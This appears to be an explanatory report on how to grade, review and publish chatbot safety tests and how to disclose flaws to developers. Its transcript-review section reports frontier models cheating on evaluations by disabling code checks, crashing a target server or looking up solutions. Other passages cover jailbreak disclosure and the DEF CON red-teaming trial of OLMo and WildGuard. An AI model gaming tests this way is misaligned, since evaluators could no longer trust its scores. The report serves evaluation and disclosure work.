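Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and shows that the same grader can overstate low rates and understate high ones. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 60% in the university's example. Below that, the raw figure is too high because the grader has many safe answers to flag by mistake.

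Testers can't assume that a grader underestimates the attack success rate just because it misses some unsafe answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calls its rates "conservative lower bounds" because its grader missed subtle harm. By the paper's own counts, that holds only if the true rate is above about 50%. Below that, the grader's false alarms would outnumber its misses, and the reported rate would be too high.

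The corrected rate is also less certain than the raw one, because it depends on estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The usual 95% interval for the raw rate, which assumes the 1,000 answers are independent, is 27% to 33% and excludes the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues' method adds the uncertainty from the 200 checked answers and gives an interval of 12% to 28% for the corrected rate. In this example, checking more answers by hand would narrow the interval much more than collecting more answers from the chatbot.

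### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the grader has the same error rates in the test as in the validation set, but the share of unsafe answers can differ. If another chatbot had a true failure rate of 40% and the grader had the same error rates on its answers, the grader would flag 45% of them, and the formula would correctly return 40%.

A change in the machine's error rates is more serious. Suppose the second chatbot also fails 20% of the time, but writes long warnings about overdoses that the machine often wrongly flags as dangerous advice. Specificity falls to 0.75, and the machine flags 38% of answers. If the university corrects this figure using the first chatbot's specificity of 0.85, it will report a failure rate of 31% and wrongly conclude that the second chatbot is much more dangerous than the first.

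*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing a validation set between models can reverse a comparison. The study used language models to grade two other models' answers to mathematics and biology exam questions. The graders were much less accurate on one model's biology answers than on the other's. In one case, sharing the validation set led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

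The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so the smaller this number is, the more it magnifies errors in the numerator. For one grader on one model's biology answers it was only 0.094, which would multiply any error by more than ten. In the university's example it is 0.75, which multiplies errors by only 1.3. Fiedler recommends reporting this number for every model in a comparison. A ranking of ten chatbots would therefore need human-checked answers from all ten, and a small tester may find it easier to grade everything by hand.

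The correction can't help if the grader finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied AI agents that carry out transactions, the automatic grader reported a defect rate of 0% for a batch in which people confirmed 23 defects. An observed rate of zero makes the formula's result zero or negative, whatever the grader's sensitivity. The study also warns against mixing units. It presents its corrections for other cases as rough illustrations because it measured sensitivity by type of defect, while the formula needs sensitivity per conversational turn.

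If correcting for the grader's errors produces a negative rate, the report should state how it handles this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an automatic grader to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets the corrected rate to zero when the observed rate is below the grader's false-alarm rate of 3.2%. It also reports the counts behind its accuracy figures (61 out of 70 for sensitivity and 91 out of 94 for specificity) and its assumption that the grader was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs it graded.

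### How well language models grade harmful answers

Several studies found that language models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for models that process sound and images, used a majority vote of five language models. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested for undesirable behaviour in AI responses, and people checked each response against the specific rule it might have broken. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two language models with three people on 80 samples of models' reasoning and final answers, and found that the two models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

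*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by contrast, found that four well-known automatic graders did little better than chance when checked against 6,642 human labels. The labels covered answers that four open-weight models gave to harmful requests, mostly under attack.

| Study | Answers that people checked | Agreement between people | Agreement between grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | 500, by three people | κ = 0.84 | κ = 0.82 overall, 0.78 for the label "harmful" |
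| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90, each by two people | κ = 0.76 | κ = 0.71 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270, by two experts | κ = 0.69 | 87% of answers |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642 | 95% in a check of 90 labelling assignments | Close to chance |

The choice of answers explains at least part of the difference. To save money, *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for answers that a StrongREJECT grader had already flagged. People rated 1,437 of these harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% of the flags were false alarms. Because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set, these answers may well have been harder than average for the other graders too. The study therefore doesn't show how accurate the graders would be on a random sample of chatbot answers. It also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody checked the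 unflagged ones.

False alarms are still a serious problem for tests that make many attempts per prompt. A grader that wrongly flags only 1% of safe answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. If the tester counts a prompt as failed after a single flag, a chatbot that never fails will appear to fail on most prompts. In the study, the attack that relied most on repeated tries looked the most successful in one comparison but fell to last place after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each prompt instead of stopping at the first.

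Using more graders didn't solve the problem, because the four graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a request and were still wrong by the human labels. So the agreement among five language models in *Omni-SafetyBench* is reassuring mainly because people also checked 500 of the answers.

Accuracy varies by subject as well. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language models agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall, but less than 60% of the time on self-harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at spotting explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Medicine is also regulated, so the reporter shouldn't rely on accuracy figures from a test about violence. Newer models may grade better, but a tester who uses one still has to check it on the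 answers being graded.

### Transcript review as a second check

A grader can apply its rule correctly and still give a misleading result, because it may check only the end of a long task. Reading the transcript, the full record of what the model did, can show whether the model earned its score.

A review of this kind led METR to lower its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

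METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual procedure. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Staff use language models, keyword searches and their own reading to flag suspicious runs. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide which scores to change.

Even careful reviewers must decide how to score a run in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, and METR published its time horizon under three scoring rules. It was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust, but publishing all three showed how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

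The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has searched its past tests for similar problems. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the test should measure and how it works in practice. A model might find the answer, for example by looking up a published solution online, or satisfy the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by disabling the checks on its code. For most of the problems they list, successful cheating appeared in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs. In an internal hacking test, the figure was 4.8%, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

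Spot checks can easily miss rare cheating. If a model cheats in 0.2% of runs, someone who reads 50 random transcripts has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. CAISI therefore has three language models review every transcript (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model receives the transcript, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, then gives a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI reported detections with an average score of at least 5. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI published.

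CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to start with a search that flags too much, because people can remove false alarms but can't recover cases they never see. It also suggests studying transcripts on which the reviewing models disagree, since these often point to unclear rules, and saving the human labels for later checks.

Transcripts can also reveal faults in the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts and reports problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. The Institute had told the models to use a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time. A low score in such a test may be weak evidence that the model could not do the task.

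For a chatbot test, a reviewer can look for answers that stopped halfway, block notices that the grader mistook for answers, and conversations in which the simulated user supplied the dangerous information and the chatbot only repeated it. Checking all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others would catch both conversations the grader wrongly flagged and ones it missed.

### What to publish about the grading

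ISED recommends disclosing the prompt and version of any language model used as a grader, the rubric given to human graders, and how extensively people checked the automatic scores. The report should also give the size of the human-checked set, how the tester chose it, how well the human graders agreed with each other, and the four counts that compare their grades with the model's. The human graders' qualifications matter because two pharmacists might agree with each other about doses as well as two students do, but each pair could be right about different answers.

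The report should list any score changes that result from a transcript review. OpenAI recommends stating which apparent successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on disqualifying them. CAISI encourages evaluators to share the transcripts, or at least their review method. Public transcripts for one coding benchmark, for example, let outsiders work out how much a loophole had affected its rankings.

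The university could fit most of this into a paragraph: "A language model graded 1,000 answers and flagged 300. Two pharmacists separately graded 200 random answers without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed on 186 (κ = 0.78). After settling their differences, they labelled 40 of the 200 answers unsafe. The model had flagged 36 of those 40 and 24 of the 160 safe answers. Corrected for the model's errors, the failure rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 28%. The appendix contains the rubric and the model's version and instructions."

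Testers can withhold a dangerous rubric, such as one that lists the correct steps for making a weapon, in the same way they would withhold dangerous prompts.

The reporter with 20 answers doesn't need an automated grader. A pharmacist and a doctor could each grade all 20 in under an hour, and the reporter could publish both counts. If the pharmacist calls six answers unsafe and the doctor agrees on only four of those, the reporter can write that both experts considered four answers unsafe and disagreed about two more.

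## Giving the developer the prompts: coordinated flaw disclosure

Even if two experts agree that a chatbot gave six unsafe answers, its developer needs the conversations to work out what went wrong. For the disclosure item on the minimum list, a report should therefore state what the tester gave the developer, when, how long before publication, and how the developer responded. The published checklists barely cover this item, and most of the detail comes from researchers who have tried since 2024 to adapt a software security practice to AI.

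### What a developer needs to reproduce a failure

Suppose the reporter who tested Orin, the invented chatbot, emails its developer: "We found that your app gives dangerous advice about medicines. Do you have a comment?" The developer's staff could type in a few questions about medicines, get safe answers and truthfully reply that they could not reproduce the problem, even though the reporter was also telling the truth.

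The developer needs the exact prompts, including spelling mistakes and attached files, because a paraphrase tests something different. It also needs the full transcripts, because a chatbot's answer can depend on everything earlier in the conversation. A question about a second dose may get a careful answer in a new chat and a careless one after ten turns about a child's fever.

Times and account details help the developer find the original conversation in its logs, which can also show which model answered and whether a filter acted. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for *FLARE-AI*, a study of systems for reporting AI flaws. The developers wanted to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it, and the user's location, which can determine which laws apply. Several also wanted a better way to identify the session than a line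 of typed text.

Logs are especially useful for AI because a rerun can miss the problem by chance. A developer who tries a prompt five times has a 59% chance of missing a failure that occurs 10% of the time. The tester should therefore tell the developer how many tries each prompt took to produce the failure. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it, so testers should save everything before they contact the developer.

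Testers should not send the developer the full transcript if a test produces sexual material involving children. Even possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime, so the tester should ask the responsible authorities what to do.

### Who should receive what

ISED suggests that evaluators decide what to share with each of three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government AI institutes, and the developer. The table applies this to the reporter's test and to an invented test in which researchers found a way around a model's safeguards.

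| Audience | ISED's principle | Test of medical advice | Test that got around safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Enough to understand the result, with little risk of misuse | All 20 questions and answers | The kind of harm, the number of attempts and a general description |
| Trusted bodies | More sensitive details, under suitable controls | Nothing extra | The method and transcripts, sent securely |
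| Developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | Questions, answers, times and account details | The method, transcripts, times and account details |

A tester may have good reason not to publish dangerous prompts, but that reason does not apply to sharing them with the developer, which already has the model and is usually the only party able to change it.

The published report can then cover disclosure in a few sentences: "On 5 March, 12 days before publication, we sent Orin's developer all 20 questions, the full answers, the times and the account's email address. On 11 March the developer told us it had found the six unsafe answers in its logs and changed the app's instructions. It disputed our grading of two of the answers. We asked the six questions again on 16 March and got one unsafe answer."

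Readers of the usual line in news stories, "We contacted the company for comment", can't tell whether the company received every prompt or a one-line summary, or whether it had two weeks or two hours to reply. If the developer did not answer, the report should say so and state what the developer had received.

### Coordinated disclosure in software security

In software security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the program's developer. The developer gets a limited time to fix the flaw, commonly 90 days, before the finder publishes the details. If the developer refuses to acknowledge the flaw, the finder can publish anyway, which gives the developer a reason to respond.

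Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe coordinated disclosure as a compromise that followed a long struggle between researchers and companies. The example they want to follow is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has accepted reports since 1988. It arranges fixes among the affected companies and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress a finding. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which disclosure greatly sped up companies' release of fixes.

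The practice needs some adaptation for AI. Security specialists define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that recommends a double dose of a medicine has no vulnerability in this sense, because nobody attacked it. The AI proposals therefore use the broader term "flaw". Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has stated for the model. Later work defines it as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has occurred.

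### Protection for testers who come forward

A tester who hands over account details also tells the developer which account may have broken its rules. Many terms of service forbid attempts to obtain harmful content, even for research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without explanation, after the artist investigated whether its image generator copied existing works.

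The paper also reports that researchers had very different ideas about whether and when to notify a company before publishing. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that it leaves out people who avoided such research, so it may understate how much the rules deter testers.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith under published rules. The legal part would commit developers not to sue these testers, to treat their work as authorised under US computer-crime law, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid it. Under the technical part, developers would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, let independent reviewers assess applications for access, and reinstate anyone suspended by mistake.

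In return, testers would examine only the systems the rules cover, avoid disrupting services or looking at other people's data, and report problems promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would break the law.

The proposed protection would depend on how testers behave, not who they are, so a journalist could qualify. The developer would no longer be the sole judge of good faith, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. But a company's promise covers only its own civil claims and cannot prevent a criminal prosecution. Under the proposal, universities and non-profits could also authorise researchers, which would help a doctoral student more than a newspaper. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model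 safety. The new scope is ambiguous, according to the paper, and a campaign group could reasonably wonder whether it was covered.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Someone has to decide whether each report describes a flaw or an ordinary mistake. Cattell and colleagues stress that everyone expects AI models to make some mistakes. A report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its developer, and even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a routine update. A report of an easy way to evade the filter is much more valuable. Some outputs, however, are unacceptable even if they occur only once.

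Their solution is to judge each report against the model card, in which a developer describes its model. The card would state the system's purpose, with measurable targets where possible, and list known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year. In one of their examples, the developer promises that a malware detector will have a false-positive rate of 0.001, and a tester could then show that the real rate was higher.

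On their short report form, the tester identifies the developer, the system and themselves, describes the flaw, states whether it is a one-off or systematic error, and explains how it contradicts the model card. The tester supports this argument with a table of sample inputs and outputs, which may contain a single sample.

The developer first checks whether the samples support the report, then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. It may ask for more data or reject the report, for example because the samples are biased. The tester can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the developer would not show the tester. If the report is accepted, the developer keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because a flaw that disappears in one version may return in the next.

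The developer writes the card, and a vague card leaves little for anyone to contradict. A proposed "common use" clause would partly address this weakness by bringing a use within scope if enough people use a chatbot for it, even if the developer never mentioned it. If many people ask Orin about medicines, its developer could not then dismiss the reporter's findings by saying that Orin is not a medical product. However, the clause would apply only if the developer adopted it.

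### The DEF CON trial

Coordinated flaw disclosure had a public trial in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a safety filter called WildGuard. The organisers had deliberately overstated the system's abilities in its model card, including by claiming that it supported all common uses of a language model.

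Most participants sent prompts through a website that logged every prompt and answer. They then wrote reports arguing that the logged answers contradicted the card. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged whether each reported problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.

In two days, participants filed 200 reports, and the panel paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. It initially sent most reports back, most often because the participant had given an example of a known kind of failure without showing that the model failed systematically.

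One security engineer was frustrated when the panel rejected several single prompts that had produced harmful answers. During the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples and kept $500 awards for evidence of systematic failure. The small awards kept people interested but encouraged them to mass-produce prompts that disguised the user's intent, so the panel soon stopped paying for those. The engineer learned to collect systematic evidence and earned $2,350, almost a third of the total paid.

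The panel's standard would be too strict for a reporter who claims only that a chatbot can recommend a fatal dose. One well-documented example is enough to support that claim, and the developer should want to see it.

The complete log was valuable because participants could not show the panel only the failures. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. An outside tester can offer the same assurance by sending the developer every transcript from the test, including the safe ones.

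Reviewing the reports also revealed a mistake in the setup. When WildGuard flagged a prompt, the system was supposed to return a fixed refusal. Instead, it prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which made the safeguards weaker than expected. Participants could not see this, so they could find a real failure and misidentify its cause.

The trial is better evidence about the quality of reports than about the whole process. Participants could talk to the panel in person, and McGregor and colleagues doubt that the event would have succeeded without those conversations. The people who decided on the reports worked for the developer or its partner, although volunteers helped participants argue their case. The event also did not settle how long testers should wait before publishing, which the paper calls an open question.

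### The 2025 flaw report template

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), whose 34 authors included lawyers, security specialists and AI researchers, combined these ideas into a larger proposal. In a talk with the same title, Longpre said that users, journalists and researchers who found a flaw tended to tell nobody, email one company or post it on social media before someone else could. The paper's standard report form should make it easier to report flaws to the people who can act on them.

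Longpre and Ruth Appel, the paper's two first authors, set out the form's main fields in a summary. Software fills in some fields, and others are optional. The table shows what the reporter could enter and how each field relates to the minimum list.

| Field | The reporter's entry | Item on the minimum list |
|---|---|---|
| System | Orin phone app, version 5.2; menu label "Orin 3 Fast" | Version; access surface |
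| Timestamps | 3 March 2026, 14:10 to 16:45 GMT, with a time for each answer | Dates |
| Description of the flaw | The app recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet | Claim |
| How to reproduce it | The exact questions, each in a new chat, with web search on | Access surface and system prompt; sampling settings |
| Policy violated | The developer's published rule on medical advice | Claim |
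| Tags for setting priorities | Health; risk of physical harm | None |
| Frequency of bad outputs | 6 of 20 questions, one try each | Numbers of prompts and samples |

The policy field serves the same purpose as the model card in the 2024 proposal. It lets the reporter respond if the developer says the behaviour was intended. For example, if Orin's rules state that the app will not recommend doses above the packet maximum, the reporter can cite that rule. If no policy covers the behaviour, the reporter can still publish, but the dispute is then about what the policy should be.

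Tags help the developer decide which reports to deal with first, and help others notice when the same flaw affects several products. The minimum list includes nothing similar because newspaper readers do not need to sort hundreds of reports.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often bad outputs appear for relevant prompts. Their summary of the form's key fields does not mention the tester's funding, the developer's reply, or how the tester graded the answers and checked the grader. The full form may cover some of these.

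Details about grading and funding matter less in a private report, because a developer with all 20 answers can grade them itself and fix a dangerous one regardless of who paid for the test. Newspaper readers usually can't do either, so a completed flaw report is a good attachment to a published test but cannot replace its account of the grading and funding.

The DEF CON organisers ran into the grading problem too. Their software gave participants no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgments in free text. McGregor and colleagues considered such labels the most powerful feature they could add. They also found that the automatic scores they provided confused people more than they helped.

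### Rules, developer programmes and a coordination centre

The 2025 proposal would have testers follow rules borrowed from security research. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) lists these as doing no harm to users, protecting privacy and reporting responsibly. Testers would also test only the systems the developer has opened to them and give the developer a chance to fix a flaw before they publish.

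Developers would give these testers a safe harbour and set up a way to receive their reports. Longpre and Appel want an interface through which testers can report anonymously and stay in contact while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw. They consider an email address inadequate. The developer would also publish a policy on what testers may examine, how they should behave and when the developer will not hold them liable. The policy should cover safety as well as security; otherwise, the reporter's findings about medicines would fall outside it.

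The paper also proposes flaw bounties, which are payments for useful reports. Bugcrowd and HackerOne run bounty programmes for other companies, and staff from both helped write the proposal. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets recommend that the AI industry adopt the software industry's "default to disclosure" approach. Both firms have long experience of handling reports and could gain business if developers followed the advice. A journalist who accepted a bounty would need to declare taking money from the company they were covering.

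The last part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. Many flaws are transferable, meaning they also appear in similar models, and one model may power dozens of apps. The centre would receive a report once and pass it to developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies, then to the public after a delay. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle developers' requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to reports by tag. Meta might subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to every report tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

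Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still calling for such a body in August 2026. Their version would also grade each flaw's severity and publish how quickly developers fix flaws. The centre's dated receipt could also settle disputes over whether a developer had received an outside tester's prompts, because it would show what the tester had sent and when. But Longpre and colleagues warn in *FLARE-AI* that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract criminals, and their own tool avoids keeping reports centrally.

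### Patching only the tested prompts

The most practical objection to advance notice is that a developer could make its chatbot answer the 20 submitted questions safely and then announce that it had solved the problem. Readers who then tried the published questions would get safe answers and might conclude that the reporter had exaggerated. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that software companies sometimes reject a report and then quietly fix the problem.

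Transcripts saved before the developer is notified preserve evidence of the original finding. The tester can also withhold some prompts from the developer and use them later to check how far a fix extends. ISED recommends withholding part of a test set because developers may train later models on published questions, but the method also works for checking fixes.

Suppose a university asks a chatbot 100 questions and gets 30 unsafe answers. It splits the questions at random into two sets of 50 and sends the developer only one set. After the developer announces a fix, the university asks all 100 again. If 1 of the 50 shared questions and 14 of the 50 withheld ones produce unsafe answers, the fix has barely helped beyond the questions the developer saw. The 95% intervals for the two rates, 0.4% to 10% and 17% to 42%, do not overlap. If the rate is low in both sets, the fix also works on questions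 the developer did not see.

A developer that disputes the original 30% can fairly ask for all the questions. The university can hand over the rest after the second test, or give them to a trusted body at the start. A reporter with only 20 questions would do better to share them all and write new ones about other medicines for the second test.

Developers can also fix more than one prompt at a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some methods can block a whole class of attacks given a few examples. If a tester withholds every prompt to keep the developer from patching only those prompts, the developer is also less likely to fix the whole class.

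### Delaying a public warning

Ninety days is a long time for parents to rely on a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses. The usual argument for waiting, that criminals could use a published method before the developer blocks it, is a good reason to delay the details of a way around safeguards. It hardly applies to ordinary questions that already produce dangerous answers, because the people at risk are the users and a warning helps them. The reporter needs to give the developer only enough time to check its logs and reply, which should take days rather than months.

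A tester who finds a way around a model's safeguards could publish that the safeguards failed but withhold the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more cautious about researchers in developers' testing programmes. They would let these researchers publish a general account only after a fix or an agreed period, but tell governments and other affected developers sooner. This caution seems sensible when the flaw lets users get help with chemical weapons, because even a hint could be useful to an attacker.

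A 90-day wait also suits chatbots poorly because they change so often. OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias, for example, received new snapshots at intervals of 43 and 62 days between June and October 2026. A tester who waited 90 days might not warn the public about a flawed version until most people had stopped using it.

Any delay before publication should have a fixed end date. In an early example, researchers told OpenAI privately about a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, waited 90 days and then published. Some developers' reporting programmes require a confidentiality agreement with no end date, which can prevent publication even after the flaw is fixed.

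### Flaws without a clean fix

A software company can often fix a security hole by changing a few lines of code, but Cattell and colleagues explain that an AI developer may have to retrain the model, redesign it or change what it is for. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to attacks on safeguards because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some attacks are much quicker to block. If Google is right about the other attacks, waiting 90 days for a complete fix makes little sense.

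But a developer can also use advance notice to confirm or correct the finding, add a filter, switch off a feature or warn its users. At DEF CON, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Documentation that participants had not seen ruled out this use, but the model card did not, so the panel changed the card to exclude legal advice.

McGregor and colleagues believe that this substantially reduced the risk of harm from responsible users. That may be true of companies that read the card before building a product, but the change to the card does little for someone who asks the model a legal question, because it did not change the model's answers.

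A published report should describe what the developer did rather than just saying the flaw was "fixed". If the developer changed the model, the report should also give the new failure rate and the number of tries used to measure it, because a change may make a failure rarer without eliminating it.

### Protecting a journalist's independence

Journalists have reason to be wary of giving a company early access to their evidence, because the company could threaten to sue, complain to the editor or give its own version to a friendlier newspaper. Close contact can also create a sense of obligation. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI staff helped people get into its access programmes.

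However, a newspaper can share its evidence with the developer without sharing the draft story. Reporters already ask companies for comment, and the prompts let a company give a useful answer. The reporter can finish testing before making contact, so that the developer cannot treat the account differently during the test. The newspaper can also set the publication date and refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement. If the story compares several chatbots, every developer should get the same material and the same amount of time to respond.

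Account details are harder to share when the conversation belongs to a confidential source, such as a teenager or a company employee. The reporter can then remove identifying details and send the rest, or use an anonymous reporting channel if the developer has one. This may prevent the developer from finding the conversation in its logs, so the published report should state what the reporter left out and why. Otherwise, readers might conclude that the conversation never happened because the developer couldn't find it.

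## Whether developers accept and act on outside reports

A reporter who decides to give Orin's developer all 20 questions and answers still has to find out where to send them. Real developers offer several reporting channels, but their most detailed rules and promises are for security flaws, such as a leak of user data. A tester who finds that an ordinary question gets a dangerous answer may have to use a general feedback form or an email address.

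### A survey of 12 reporting systems

*FLARE-AI*, by Longpre and colleagues, compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, accessed between July 2025 and January 2026. Four were developers' forms, one from Anthropic, one from Google and two from OpenAI. The other eight came from the CERT Coordination Center; CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency; MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems; Mozilla's bounty platform, 0DIN; three public databases of AI failures (AVID, AIID and AIAAIC); and the OECD, whose reporting framework some governments use internally.

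Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine have a way to make a report public, and eight share reports with other affected organisations or coordinate a response. In the table, an incident has already caused harm or broken a policy, while a hazard or vulnerability could lead to an incident. Security specialists use "vulnerability" for software threats.

| System | Accepts | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Route to publication | Sharing or coordination |
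|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI content form | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | No | Yes |
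| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No | No | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | Yes | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | All three | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC | All three | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD framework | All three | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Among the developers' forms, only OpenAI's content form accepted safety incidents, and it offered no anonymity, no route to publication and no coordination. Someone reporting 20 answers about medicines would have got worse terms than anyone else writing to these companies. A "yes" in the table shows only what a system's rules allow. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

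Most of the forms also don't ask for details that developers say they need. They ask only for the model's name or leave everything else to a free-text box, as Google's form does. Testers should therefore include the version and the access surface without being asked, although the paper doesn't count how many forms have separate fields for these. Testers should also state when they plan to publish, because recipients use this to decide which reports are urgent and only the CERT and Google forms ask about it.

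In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write that many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. They estimate that even someone who knows where to report could spend a day or more filling in forms to send one flaw to a dozen organisations.

### How the FLARE-AI tool works

FLARE-AI is also the name of the open-source website that the team built to reduce this work. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the flaw involves such material, the site blocks the normal submission and refers the user to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability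 or hazard. The reporter's finding about Orin would presumably be a hazard, because it had no known victim and no attacker.

The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows users only those relevant to their type of report. The core of a report covers the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, its impact, the time, and what happened. Contact details are optional. A tester can add the steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics on how often it occurs, and a session identifier that helps the developer find the conversation in its logs. A tester who doesn't know which model answered can choose "unknown".

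Longpre and colleagues developed the form with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. Many fields are optional because people who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted a detailed one. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had previously found.

Some of the resulting changes were small but sensible. The label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the original wording seemed to make reporters admit to breaking the rules. The form also got separate questions about harm to individuals and harm to society. A chatbot that flatters its users may do little damage to any one of them but a lot across millions.

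The finished report is a file with labelled data that other organisations' software can read. The labels let a program recognise the model, link it to its developer and convert the report into the format a particular database uses. The site then suggests recipients. A user can also download the file without leaving a copy on the server, which would suit a newspaper that wants to control who sees its evidence.

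The tool could make reports more complete, but the paper doesn't show that developers fix more flaws as a result. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research how the tool affects the number of reports and how quickly they are handled.

### Promised routes and working routes

The paper describes a site that can send one report to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. But Zhu and colleagues called the version that went online on 1 July 2026 a demonstration and said that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gave users a list of recipients and a file they could send on their own. Wider delivery has apparently not been announced since then.

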